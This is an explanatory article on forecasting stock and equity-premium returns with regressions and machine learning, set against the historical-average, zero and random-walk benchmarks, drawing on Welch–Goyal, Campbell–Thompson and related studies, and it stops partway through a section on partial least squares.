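# Can machine learning forecast stock returns better than the historical average or a random walk?

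## What is being forecast, and against what

Forecasting stock returns means predicting how much a share, or the stock market as a whole, will gain or lose over a coming period, most often the next month. Economists have long doubted that this can be done. *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* (Guo and Wachter, 2026) traces the doubt to Louis Bachelier, a French mathematician who in 1900 modelled stock prices as a random walk, a path whose next step nobody can predict from the earlier ones. The economic argument is that if investors could see that stocks were about to do unusually well, they would buy at once and push the price up until the unusual gain was gone. In the 1980s, however, researchers found that quantities such as the ratio of dividends to prices were correlated with later returns. Researchers have searched for predictors ever since, most recently with machine learning.

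Forecasters nearly always work with the excess return, the return on a stock or index minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills over the same period. In Guo and Wachter's long US sample, the market's excess return averages 0.58% a month, with a standard deviation of 4.78%. A typical month's surprise is thus about eight times as large as the average gain, which accounts for most of the difficulty in forecasting returns.

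### Two tasks

One task is to forecast the next excess return of the whole market, also called the equity premium. With one return a month, thirty years of data contain only 360 outcomes to learn from. The usual predictors describe the state of the market or the economy, such as dividends relative to prices, the Treasury bill rate, and the gap between long and short interest rates. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 46 such variables, 17 old ones and 29 proposed since 2008.

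The other task is to forecast differences in returns between stocks in the same month, known as the cross-section. *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018), a broad comparison of methods on US shares, used almost 30,000 stocks from 1957 to 2016, with more than 6,200 in an average month. It used 94 characteristics for each stock, such as size, volatility and return over the past year. This provides far more data, but each additional stock adds little new information because stocks rise and fall together. Gu and colleagues therefore judge whether a model has too many predictors by counting months, not stock-months.

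A model can forecast the market badly and still rank stocks well. Suppose it forecasts returns of 2% for stock A and 1% for stock B, and the market then falls, so that A loses 4% and B loses 5%. Both forecasts are badly wrong, but the ranking is right, and an investor who bought A and sold short an equal amount of B made one percentage point. Long-short portfolios, which buy the stocks with high forecasts and sell short those with low ones, rely on the ranking because the market's movement largely cancels out.

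For either task the starting point is linear regression, which gives each predictor one coefficient and picks the coefficients that minimise the squared errors on past data. With hundreds of predictors and such noisy data, it mostly fits the noise. Ridge regression keeps the linear form but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero and makes the forecasts steadier. Tree ensembles drop the linear form and combine many regression trees. A regression tree sorts observations by a chain of yes-or-no splits (is the firm small? if so, is its book value low relative to its price?) and forecasts the average past return of the group in which a stock lands. Because the second split applies only to small firms, the tree captures an interaction, meaning that the effect of one predictor depends on another. A single tree overfits easily, so a random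 forest averages many trees grown on resampled data, while boosting adds up many tiny trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left. A neural network passes the predictors through one or more layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function, for example by setting negative values to zero. Without these layers, the network would be a linear regression. The layers let it approximate almost any smooth relationship, but even a small network with four predictors and one layer of five units has 31 parameters to estimate.

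### Three simple rivals

Researchers compare each model's forecasts with a forecast that needs no model. Three such forecasts are common, and each corresponds to a view of how prices move.

The **historical average** forecast is that the next excess return will equal the mean of all past ones. It follows from a random walk with drift, in which each month's (log) price equals last month's price plus a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shock averages zero and is unrelated to anything in the past, so the best forecast of the return is the fixed amount, the same every month. That amount is unknown, and the natural estimate of it is the average of past returns. Cochrane (1999), in *Portfolio advice for a multifactor world*, compares such returns to coin flips: after a price drop, a later rise is no more likely than it was before. The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* gives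 the same rule for price levels. The average past change is the last price minus the first, divided by the number of steps, so the forecast extends a straight line from the first price through the last, and the prices in between have no effect on it.

The **no-change** forecast is that tomorrow's price will equal today's. It follows if the price is a martingale, a sequence whose expected next value, given its history, is its present value. A random walk without drift is a martingale, but a martingale's shocks can also vary in size predictably, as long as their average stays at zero. The no-change forecast looks very accurate on a chart of price levels because a price is usually close to the previous day's, so an R² computed on levels is almost useless for measuring forecasting skill.

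The **zero** forecast is that the next excess return will be zero, meaning that stocks will do exactly as well as Treasury bills. This differs from forecasting no change in price, although the two are close over a month. If the price stays flat while the dividend yield is 2% a year and bills pay 4%, the excess return is minus 2% a year, or about minus 0.17% a month. A zero expected excess return requires the value of a stock holding with dividends reinvested, measured relative to money kept in bills, to be a martingale, rather than the price alone. Most economists would expect the market as a whole to have a premium above zero, because investors who dislike risk want compensation for holding stocks, so a forecast of zero is deliberately pessimistic.

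### The score, and one forecast origin

The standard measure is the out-of-sample R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(rₜ − fₜ)² / Σ(rₜ − bₜ)²

Here rₜ is the actual return in month t, fₜ is the model's forecast and bₜ is the benchmark's. Both forecasts use only data up to month t − 1. A value of 0.5% means that the model's summed squared errors were 0.5% smaller than the benchmark's. This R² is often negative, unlike the ordinary R² of a regression with a constant, which cannot be negative on the data used to fit it.

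*Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (Campbell and Thompson, 2008), the source of the formula used in much later work, uses the historical average as its benchmark. That average includes returns back to 1871, even where a predictor's own data began decades later. This favours the benchmark, but Campbell and Thompson kept it because a real investor would have had the same advantage.

For example, a forecaster at the end of December 1986, just before the test period of Gu and colleagues begins, predicts the market return for January 1987. An expanding window includes every month since the data start. If they start in March 1957, as in that study, the window holds 358 months, and the historical average is the mean return over those months. A rolling window has a fixed length. With 12 months, it covers January to December 1986, and its mean is a trailing average forecast. Once the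 January return is known, the forecaster records one squared error for the model and one for the benchmark. The forecast origin then moves to the end of January 1987. The expanding window now holds 359 months, while the rolling window has added January 1987 and dropped January 1986. Thirty years of monthly forecasts produce 360 pairs of squared errors to add up.

The same forecast can beat one benchmark and lose to another. In a made-up example, the historical average monthly return is 0.6%, the average over the last twelve months is 1.5%, the model forecasts 0.9%, and the market then returns −2.0%. In squared percentage points, the model's error is 8.41, which is worse than the historical average's 6.76 but better than the twelve-month average's 12.25.

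Models also need windows of past data. Gu and colleagues fitted theirs on 1957 to 1974, used 1975 to 1986 to choose settings such as the strength of the penalty, and then forecast 1987. For the next year's forecast, they extended the fitting period to 1957–1975 and moved the twelve-year validation period to 1976–1987, so the study used an expanding window for fitting and a rolling one for validation. Expanding windows are more common for market forecasts, according to *Pockets of Predictability (Post #4)* (Systematically Biased, 2026), a post in a newsletter on whether finance research replicates. They work poorly when the relationship between predictor and return shifts. A rolling window reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it, and it uses less data.

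### What a benchmark costs

Giving up data has a price, and under the simplest assumptions it is easy to work out. Suppose that expected excess returns really are constant: each month's return is μ plus an independent shock with variance σ². The mean of the last n months is then μ plus the average of n old shocks. Subtract it from next month's return and μ cancels, which leaves the new shock minus the average of the old ones. The two are independent, so their variances add:

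expected squared error = σ² + σ²/n

The first term would remain even if μ were known exactly. The second is the error from estimating μ, which is 1/n of the variance. The textbook section *Prediction intervals* gives the same result as a standard deviation, σ√(1 + 1/n) for n observations. With 12 months of data, the estimation error is about 8% of the variance, and with 600 months it is under 0.2%.

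The zero forecast has no estimation error, but it misses the true mean by μ every month, which adds μ² to the expected squared error. As a fraction of the variance, this is μ²/σ², the square of the monthly Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation), or about 1.5% for Guo and Wachter's market figures. The last column below shows the R² that a forecaster who knew the true constant mean could expect against each benchmark.

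| Benchmark for the market | Extra squared error, share of variance | R² from knowing the constant mean |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing average, 12 months | 8.3% | 7.7% |
| Trailing average, 60 months | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Average of 240 months | 0.42% | 0.41% |
| Average of 600 months | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Zero forecast | 1.5% | 1.5% |

None of the forecasts in this table try to predict when the market will rise. The one in the last column is the same number every month, yet it earns an R² of 7.7% against the 12-month average, which would be very high if it reflected skill. A forecast of zero would score about 6% against the same average. On these figures, an average needs roughly 68 months of data to beat the zero forecast. An R² for the market therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used, and a long historical average is much the hardest of these benchmarks to beat.

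For individual stocks, the order reverses and zero is the harder benchmark. A single stock is far more volatile than the market relative to its average return, and many stocks have short histories. Gu and colleagues found that a stock's own historical average forecasts so much worse than zero that using it as the benchmark raises every method's monthly R² by about three percentage points. By the arithmetic above, that is roughly the loss in R² from estimating a mean over 33 months. They therefore measure stock-level forecasts against zero, so their R² values are not comparable with market figures computed against the historical average.

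Estimation error also makes a model's forecasts worse. Guo and Wachter calculate by how much for a regression of the market's return on one predictor, estimated from t months of data. Estimating the constant adds 1/t of the return variance to the expected squared error, just as estimating the historical average does, and estimating the slope adds about another 1/t. The errors from the two constants cancel in the comparison, so as a rule of thumb the expected out-of-sample R² is the true R² minus 1/t. With a true R² of 0.3% and 240 months of data, the expected out-of-sample R² is 0.3% minus 0.42%, or about −0.1%, even though the predictor works. A negative out-of-sample R² is therefore weaker evidence against predictability than it looks, and some statistical tests of forecast accuracy correct for this. Campbell and Thompson acknowledge the point but set it aside because they were asking which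 forecast had done better, as an investor choosing between the two would.

### Why a tiny R² can matter

Values such as 0.3% or 0.5% sound negligible. Whether they are depends on what an investor could earn without the forecast, and Campbell and Thompson show how to make the comparison. Write the excess return as μ + x + ε, where x is the part that a predictor reveals in advance and ε is the remaining shock. The true R² is the variance of x divided by the total variance. In a month when the investor knows x, the Sharpe ratio on offer is (μ + x) divided by the standard deviation of ε. Cochrane, who had published a version of the calculation nine years earlier, gives the step that links months together: the square of the best long-run Sharpe ratio is the average of the squared month-by-month ones. Squaring and averaging gives (μ² + variance of x) / (variance of ε), and dividing top and bottom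 by the total variance turns this into

SR* = √((SR² + R²) / (1 − R²))

where SR is the Sharpe ratio from buying and holding and SR* the one available to an investor who holds more when the forecast is high and less when it is low.

The Sharpe ratio and R² in the formula must refer to the same period. The S&P 500 had an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.51 over the thirty test years of Gu and colleagues. Dividing by √12 gives 0.147 a month, whose square is 0.0217. A monthly R² of 0.5% adds 0.005 to that, an increase of nearly a quarter, and the formula gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.164 a month, or about 0.57 a year. Combining the annual 0.51 with a monthly R² gives 0.52, which misses most of the gain. A monthly R² of 1% would give an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.62, and 2% would give 0.71.

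Campbell and Thompson's example uses US data since 1871, with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.108, or 1.2% when squared. One of their predictors, the ratio of the market's ten-year average earnings to its price, had a monthly out-of-sample R² of 0.43%. They divide 0.43 by 1.2 and conclude that the predictor could raise an investor's average excess return by 36%. Part of that increase is compensation for the extra risk of taking larger positions at times. The Sharpe ratio, which adjusts for risk, rises by about 17%.

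The same arithmetic can also be used to check whether a claimed R² is implausibly high. A monthly R² of 5% would imply a Sharpe ratio of about 0.95, nearly double that of the market, for an investor who only moves money between an index fund and Treasury bills. Campbell and Thompson conclude that investors should suspect regressions with a large R² of being spurious. They allow larger values at longer horizons because the squared Sharpe ratio of holding stocks also grows with the horizon.

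The formula also makes generous assumptions, namely that the true R² is known, the variance of the shocks is constant, and trading is free and unlimited. When Campbell and Thompson measured what investors would pay for the forecasts, they barred short selling and capped stocks at 150% of wealth, but they left out trading costs. Uncertainty about the true relationship may matter more than trading limits or costs. Cochrane reports calculations by the economist Nicholas Barberis in which almost all the benefit of timing the market by its dividend-price ratio disappears once the investor allows for uncertainty about the regression's coefficients.

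## The case that nothing reliably beats the historical average for the market

Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch have argued since the early 2000s that no known predictor of the equity premium reliably beats the historical average. After circulating a paper on dividend ratios in 2002, they put most of the popular predictors through one common test. Their working paper, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal and Welch, 2004), concluded that "not a single one" would have helped a real investor and that most would have done harm. They exchanged drafts with Campbell and Thompson, who interpreted the same data more favourably, before publishing a slightly milder final version under the same title (Welch and Goyal, 2007). In it, they reserve judgement on one predictor and allow that some forecasts five years ahead deserve more study. Otherwise, they hold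 that an investor would have done just as well by assuming that the equity premium was "like it always has been".

Welch and Goyal argue only that researchers have yet to find a variable that robustly forecasts the premium, not that the premium is constant or that nobody could ever forecast it. Their conclusion went against the prevailing opinion. In 2001 the economists Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson had written that it was "now widely accepted" that dividend ratios, earnings ratios and other indicators predict excess returns.

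### The predictors and the test

Several of the predictors are valuation ratios. The dividend-price ratio divides the last twelve months of dividends on the S&P 500 by the index's price, the earnings-price ratio does the same with earnings, and the book-to-market ratio divides the accounting value of the companies in the Dow Jones Industrial Average by their market value. If prices are low relative to dividends, either dividends will grow slowly or later returns will be high, so a ratio that fails to forecast dividends ought to forecast returns. The interest-rate predictors are the Treasury bill rate, the long-term bond yield, the gap between them (the term spread) and the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds. The issuance variables measure how much companies raise by selling shares, on the theory that companies sell when shares are expensive. Net issuance is the value of new shares, less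 buybacks and dividends, divided by the value of the market, while the equity share is the fraction of newly raised corporate money that comes from shares instead of debt. The list also includes inflation, the market's recent volatility and the ratio of business investment to existing capital.

For their main test, Welch and Goyal used annual returns going back to 1872, which averaged 4.85% a year above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 17.79%. They regressed the equity premium on the previous year's value of one predictor at a time, starting with 20 years of data and adding each new year as they forecast the premium up to 2005. They compared these forecasts with the historical average. Because the choice of starting date is arbitrary, they repeated the test with forecasts beginning in 1965, and again using only data from 1927 onward.

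The table gives R² in percent for six of the predictors. Welch and Goyal adjust it slightly down for the number of coefficients. The in-sample columns use one regression fitted to all the years, and the columns for 1976–2005 show how the forecasts did in the last 30 years of the data.

| Predictor | In-sample, all years | Out-of-sample, all years | In-sample, 1976–2005 | Out-of-sample, 1976–2005 |
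|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.5 | −2.1 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1.1 | −1.8 | −2.1 | −6.0 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2 | −1.7 | −12.4 | −29.3 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 6.6 | −1.8 | −8.1 | −18.0 |
| Net issuance | 8.2 | −5.1 | −5.1 | −8.6 |
| Equity share of issuance | 9.2 | 2.0 | −10.4 | −15.3 |

Of the 17 models that Welch and Goyal could fit to the full annual sample, 12 were not significant even in-sample. Only the equity share beat the historical average by a statistically significant margin out-of-sample, and it too did worse than the average in the last 30 years of the sample.

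Using more predictors at once made the forecasts much worse. A "kitchen sink" regression on all of them had an in-sample R² of 13.8% but an out-of-sample R² of −139%, so its squared errors were more than twice those of the historical average. Welch and Goyal also tried a rule that considers every combination of predictors and each year picks the one with the smallest forecast errors so far. Its out-of-sample R² was −22.5%. These regressions are unpenalised, so the results show how badly least squares overfits a short, noisy series, but not how a method built to resist overfitting would do.

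One apparent success depended on look-ahead bias, the use of information that a forecaster could not have had at the time. Lettau and Ludvigson's variable cay measures how far consumption departs from the level that wealth and income would suggest. They estimated the normal relationship between the three from the whole sample, including years after the forecast date. Built this way, cay has an out-of-sample R² of 16.8%. When Welch and Goyal estimated the relationship from past data only, the R² fell to −4.3%.

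Monthly forecasts gave similar results. Of 18 predictors, only the equity share had both a significant in-sample fit and a positive out-of-sample R² (0.14%). Ruling out negative forecasts, as Campbell and Thompson recommend, lets a few others beat the historical average over the whole period but not over the last 30 years. Welch and Goyal also mixed each annual forecast with the historical average. Some mixture always beats the average in hindsight, but almost every mixture lost to it when Welch and Goyal chose the weights from past errors alone. *How to Dominate the Historical Average* (2024) reports that its own conservative way of using a predictor beats the average.

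### A running score

A single R² for eighty or a hundred years hides when a model earned it. Welch and Goyal therefore plot a running total of the benchmark's squared errors minus the model's:

Dₜ = Σ [(rₛ − bₛ)² − (rₛ − fₛ)²], summed over all forecasts up to year t

Here rₛ is the actual return in year s, bₛ the historical average and fₛ the model's forecast. The plotted line rises in years when the model's forecast was closer to the actual return than the average was, and falls in years when it was further away. If the line ends above zero, the model was more accurate overall. To see how the model would have done from 1965 onwards, a reader can redraw the zero line at the plotted line's height in that year.

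Large surprises dominate this total because the errors are squared. In a made-up example, the historical average is 6%, the model forecasts 0%, and the market falls by 30%. The average's squared error is 36² = 1,296 and the model's is 30² = 900, so the line rises by 396. If the model makes the same forecast in a year when the market returns 6%, the line falls by 36. One crash can therefore offset eleven ordinary years in which the model was too pessimistic, and a model can look good over half a century because it happened to be bearish once at the right time.

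For many of the predictors, much of the out-of-sample gain came from the oil-shock recession of 1973 to 1975. The S&P 500 fell by about 41% between October 1973 and September 1974, then recovered much of the loss by June 1975. The dividend-price ratio performed best from 1937 to 1984, but more than half of its out-of-sample gain came from the oil shock, as did about half of the investment-capital ratio's. The equity share's significant result also came from that episode, and the book-to-market ratio did very well up to it but badly from 1975 to 2000. One exception is the dividend yield, which divides dividends by the price a year earlier and gained little from the oil shock. It did well in the Depression, from the Second World War to 1958 and in the market decline of 2000–2002, but its errors from 1958 to 1965 and from 1995 to 2000 were so large that it did worse than the historical average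 overall.

Welch and Goyal give arguments for and against excluding the oil shock. The years in which models forecast well were consecutive and came from one unusual event, so they hardly count as independent successes. But nobody could have identified such a period in advance without a model, and a model that forecasts well in a large shock deserves some credit for it. Welch and Goyal find it stronger evidence that no model did well out-of-sample in the 30 years afterwards.

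Estimation error cannot account for the dividend-price ratio's poor forecasts from 1976 to 2005. As a rule of thumb, estimating a slope from t observations lowers out-of-sample R² by about 1/t, which averages about 1.7 percentage points for a regression that starts with 20 annual observations and ends with 133. The ratio's R² of −2.1% over the whole period is therefore not far from what a weak but genuine predictor would score. From 1976 to 2005, though, each regression had more than a century of data, so estimation error should have lowered R² by less than 1 percentage point, yet R² was −15.1%. Welch and Goyal point out that scarce data should hurt early forecasts more than late ones, but their models did well early and badly late.

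The in-sample plot, which uses coefficients fitted to all the years at once, further separates the two explanations. If a model failed only because its coefficients were poorly estimated at the time, its in-sample line would keep rising after 1975. Instead, the line fell for every predictor in the table, which means that even coefficients fitted with hindsight did worse than a constant over those 30 years.

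### Twenty-nine newer variables

Researchers kept proposing predictors after the 2007 study, knowing what test their work would face. Goyal and colleagues, joined by Athanasse Zafirov, re-examined 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the 17 old ones. They first reproduced the original findings on the original data. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, which describes a draft of the study with data to 2020, they succeeded for all but two of the papers, where there were problems with the data. The failures that followed therefore came from adding a few years of data, not from errors in the original calculations.

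The published version uses data through the end of 2021. More than a third of the 29 new variables were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample. That leaves at most about ten, and Goyal and colleagues describe only a small number of variables as still performing reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample. They reported in the abstract of an earlier draft that a majority of the variables had lost in-sample support.

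This test is lenient because the original studies' data ended between 2000 and 2017, so most of the sample consists of years in which researchers had already found the variables to work. Guo and Wachter find the poor results all the more surprising because the field had adopted both the out-of-sample test and Campbell and Thompson's restriction.

In the draft with data to 2020, five of the 46 variables passed the statistical tests, and the researchers then tried them out as trading rules. The rules bought the market when the forecast was good and sold it short when it was bad, and some of them scaled the position to the forecast. None of the five beat buying and holding by a significant margin under any of the four rules, as UCLA Anderson Review reports:

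- Growth in consumer spending in the fourth quarter, where high growth goes with low returns the next year, did best. It beat buying and holding under three of the rules, but only just.
- Accruals, the part of reported profits that firms have not yet received in cash, also won narrowly under three rules. Most of the gain came from the crash of 2000–2002.
- Banks' credit standards, from a Federal Reserve survey, forecast well out-of-sample, but much of the success came in the first four years.
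- The investment-capital ratio did poorly from 1975 to 1998 and better since, yet it lost to buying and holding under three rules.
- The Treasury bill rate did well statistically and poorly as a trading rule.

Half of all the variables lost money under the simplest rule, which only chose between buying and selling short. The variance risk premium, the most cited of the new variables, was among the failures. It measures how much the volatility implied by option prices exceeds the volatility the market has shown.

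The investment-capital ratio also shows that these verdicts can change in either direction. Its annual forecasts did worse than the historical average over the 30 years to 2005, but with data to 2020 and quarterly forecasts, it was one of the few predictors that held up.

### Why the predictors fail

The explanation Welch and Goyal emphasize most is that the coefficients are unstable. A regression on the dividend-price ratio assumes that a given rise in the ratio predicts the same change in returns in 1950 as in 2000. They ran a standard stability test on data starting in 1927 and rejected stability for all the monthly models and all but three of the annual ones. In the draft of *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II* with data through 2020, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov list each variable's coefficient in the first and second halves of its sample. The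 coefficients below are comparable only within a row, because the forecast horizons differ.

| Predictor | Coefficient, first half | Coefficient, second half | Out-of-sample R², % |
|---|---|---|---|
| cay | 2.64 | −0.54 | −11.6 |
| Variance risk premium | 1.03 | −0.08 | −8.9 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 1.02 | −0.02 | −1.4 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.97 | 0.04 | −1.2 |
| Treasury bill rate | −0.50 | −0.26 | 0.1 |
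| Investment-capital ratio | −2.17 | −0.93 | 2.3 |
| Credit standards | −2.20 | −1.24 | 2.6 |
| Accruals | 4.70 | 7.16 | 16.7 |

In the first four rows, the coefficient changes sign or falls almost to zero, and the forecasts do worse than the historical average. In the other four, it keeps its sign and the forecasts beat the average, although for three of them the coefficient roughly halves. Even a stable coefficient does not guarantee a better forecast. A consumption measure proposed in 2020 has almost the same coefficient in both halves (−1.84 and −1.57), but its out-of-sample R² is −1.2%. Small changes in how a variable is defined also matter. One annual version of a cash-flow variable has an out-of-sample R² of 5.2%, and another has −7.3%.

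The table also supports a less severe reading. Welch and colleagues advise readers to ignore any variable without in-sample significance, which rules out some that beat the average. Short interest, the volume of shares sold short, scored 0.74% out-of-sample, which would be a useful gain if real. But its coefficient was close to zero in the first half of the sample, so nearly all the evidence for it is recent.

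Many predictors are also very persistent, which makes them look more informative than they are. Welch and Goyal put the correlation between one month's dividend-price ratio and the next month's at 0.993, which means an unusually high ratio takes about eight years to fall halfway back to normal. The 79 years from 1927 to 2005 contain only about ten periods of that length. Persistence can also make forecasts wrong for years at a time. The dividend-price ratio fell as share prices rose in the 1990s, and from January 1992 the monthly model based on it forecast a negative equity premium, through several of the best years in the market's history.

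A predictor's persistence also biases the regression. When prices jump, the return is high and the dividend-price ratio falls in the same month. In a short sample, a persistent ratio appears to return to its mean faster than it really does, and because its falls coincide with price gains, the regression overstates how strongly a high ratio predicts those gains. Welch and Goyal allowed for this by simulating 10,000 histories in which returns were unpredictable and the predictor was as persistent as the real one, then counting how often the fit was as good as the actual one. They also tried two published corrections to the coefficients. One raised the number of significant monthly predictors from three to eight, but neither improved the out-of-sample forecasts.

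Tests over longer horizons have very few independent observations, although valuation ratios should matter more over five years than over one month. The investment-capital ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 13% for five-year returns, and 28% in the last 30 years. At the end of 1997 it implied a return of about −1% over the next five years, while the historical average implied 31%. The market then returned −23%. But the five-year periods overlap, so the model's better forecasts from 1996 to 2000 largely reflected the same crash. The whole test period contains fewer than eight non-overlapping five-year periods. Welch and Goyal thought the variable was promising but declined to endorse it.

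Selection may also explain some of the apparent successes. Journals prefer positive findings, and every researcher searches the same history of US returns, so some variables will fit it by luck. Welch and Goyal illustrated this with 90 variants of the dividend and earnings ratios. Of these, 27 were significant in-sample, and five of those also beat the historical average significantly out-of-sample, but none did well in the last three decades. To benefit, an investor would have had to pick the right five beforehand and abandon them after the oil shock. The economists Campbell Harvey and Yan Liu, whose work UCLA Anderson Review cites, conclude that the standard of proof should rise with the number of tests researchers have run.

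A kinder explanation is that the predictors were real until investors learned of them and traded the profit away. UCLA Anderson Review notes the five predictors that still passed in the 2020 data were among the least cited. The dates don't fit this explanation well, at least for the older variables. The book-to-market ratio stopped working after 1975, but the papers that proposed it as a market predictor appeared in 1997 and 1998. The Treasury bill rate and the investment-capital ratio were published as predictors in 1987 and 1991, yet both are among the five that still pass.

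## The case that small gains survive when forecasts are restrained

Some researchers take a middle position. They accept most of Welch and Goyal's evidence but think the market's excess return is slightly predictable. They argue that ordinary regressions forecast worse than the historical average because their estimation error is larger than the signal, and that a forecaster who limits that error can keep a small gain.

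The argument starts from a standard way of splitting up a forecast's expected squared error:

expected squared error = σ² + bias² + variance of the forecast

Here σ² is the variance of the unpredictable shock. The bias is the forecast's average error, and the last term measures how much the forecast would change if the forecaster had used data from a different period. Least squares keeps the bias low, but its forecasts have high variance.

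Take the earlier example of a predictor with a true R² of 0.3%, estimated from 240 months, and suppose the forecaster multiplies the estimated slope by a fraction w. With t months of data, the expected out-of-sample R² becomes roughly

R² − (1 − w)²R² − w²/t

At w = 1 the result is −0.12%, as before. Halving the slope (w = 0.5) loses about 0.08 points of signal but cuts the estimation error from 0.42 to 0.10 points, which raises the expected result to +0.12% without any new data. At w = 0 the forecast is just the historical average.

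### Signs and floors

Campbell and Thompson ran one-variable regressions like those of Welch and Goyal, but restrained the forecasts with two rules taken from investment theory. If the slope had the opposite sign from the one expected, they used the historical average instead. If the forecast equity premium was negative, they set it to zero, since theory implies a positive premium.

Both rules address particular failures. In the early 1930s the earnings-price ratio was very high, which should have led to a forecast of high returns, but the regression's estimated slope was negative, so it forecast a negative premium. In the 1960s and 1990s valuation ratios were so low that regressions again produced negative forecasts. The table gives Campbell and Thompson's monthly out-of-sample R², in percent, for eight of their twelve predictors. The forecasts start in 1927 or later, depending on the data,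 and end in 2005.

| Predictor | No rule | Sign rule | Zero floor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Ten-year earnings-price ratio | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Long-term bond yield | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Default spread | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
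| Net issuance | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Consumption-wealth variables | −1.36 | −1.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Without the rules, five of the twelve predictors beat the historical average, and with both rules eight did. None reached 0.6%.

One objection is that the sign rule uses hindsight. Campbell and Thompson took the expected sign from a regression on the full sample, which an investor in 1940 did not have. This hardly matters for valuation ratios, since theory gives the sign without any data, but theory is less clear about inflation or bond yields. The zero floor uses no hindsight, and it accounts for the entire improvement in the last two rows and the rows for the book-to-market ratio and the bond yield. Campbell and Robert Shiller had already written in 2001 that they did not find their own regression's very low forecasts credible.

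A more serious objection is that the gains from economic constraints lie mostly in the distant past, as noted in *Does a lot help a lot?* (2018), a study of ways to pool many predictors. Campbell and Thompson's own subsamples fit that description. From 1980 to 2005, an unrestricted regression on the ten-year earnings-price ratio had a monthly R² of −1.06%. Bounding the slope between zero and one and requiring a positive intercept raised the R² to −0.06%, which removed most of the loss but did not produce a gain.

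Campbell and Thompson (2005), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, an earlier version of their study, argued that a variable that predicts returns with a stable coefficient is still quite likely to do badly for a long stretch. A rough calculation supports them. If a predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.5% and the forecaster knows its exact coefficient, the forecaster's monthly advantage over the historical average in squared error has a mean of 0.5% of the return variance and a standard deviation of about 14% of it. Over 25 years, the forecaster still has about a one-in-four chance of doing worse than the historical average. A 25-year record, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence about whether a small signal exists.

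### Averaging many small regressions

Rapach, Strauss and Zhou (2010), in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction*, accepted that single predictors do not beat the historical average consistently. They blamed uncertainty about which regression is right and instability in all of them, and they recommended combining the forecasts. In its simplest form the forecaster runs one regression for each of N predictors and takes the mean:

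f = (1/N) Σ fᵢ, where fᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢxᵢ

A made-up example shows why averaging forecasts helps. Suppose the true expected return for next month is 0.5%, and three regressions forecast 1.5%, −0.3% and 0.9%. Their squared errors around the true value are 1.00, 0.64 and 0.16, which average 0.60. The mean of the three forecasts is 0.7%, and its squared error is 0.04, because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. The difference, 0.56, is the variance of the three forecasts around their mean.

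That difference of 0.56 is the same whatever the market return is. If the return is −2.0%, the three squared errors average 7.85 and the combined forecast's is 7.29. A combined forecast's squared error can never be higher than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be higher than that of the historical average, which was 6.76 for the same return in the earlier example.

How much the variance falls depends on how similar the errors are. If each forecast's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the mean is

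v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If 15 forecasts have equally variable, uncorrelated errors, the error variance of their average is 7% of a single forecast's. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, it is 53%, and adding more forecasts can't bring it below 50%. Valuation ratios share the same stock price, so their errors tend to move together, and adding a fifth ratio helps less than adding an interest rate would.

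Averaging also shrinks the forecast toward the historical average. Each regression's forecast equals the average return plus a slope times the predictor's distance from its own mean, so combining N regressions cuts every slope to 1/N of its estimated size. With 15 predictors, the combined forecast stays close enough to the historical average that it rarely makes a large mistake and cannot make a large gain.

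Rapach and colleagues found that combining forecasts gave statistically and economically significant gains consistently over time. They attributed these gains to the combined forecast's lower volatility and its links with the real economy. Faria and Verona (2024), in *Forecast combination in the frequency domain*, refine the method by allowing predictability to differ between slow and fast movements in the data, and report markedly more accurate forecasts than ordinary combination. Jacobsen, Jiang and Zhang (2019), in *Equity Premium Prediction with Bagged Machine Learning*, use a form of bagging, the averaging over resampled data that random forests also use, and report substantial improvements for many models.

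*Forecasting US Stock Returns* (McMillan, 2018) reports less encouraging results. Across its full set of 25 predictors, linear models, non-linear models and combinations tended not to beat the historical average at forecasting quarterly returns. Each new weighting scheme is another search through the same US data, so this broad test deserves at least as much weight as the improved methods.

### Penalties and a single index

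A forecaster can also put all the predictors into one regression and restrain the coefficients directly. The elastic net chooses them to minimise

Σ(rₜ − a − Σ bⱼxⱼ)² + λ₁ Σ|bⱼ| + λ₂ Σ bⱼ²

where the xⱼ are the predictors' values a month earlier. The λ₂ term is the ridge penalty. The λ₁ term sets the weakest coefficients to exactly zero; used alone, it gives the method called the lasso. The forecaster usually picks the penalties by checking which values forecast best on held-out past data. With a signal this weak, the check is itself very noisy.

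Partial least squares compresses the predictors into one index before running any regression. It weights each predictor by its past covariance with the following return:

z = Σ cⱼxⱼ, where cⱼ is the covariance of xⱼ with the next return

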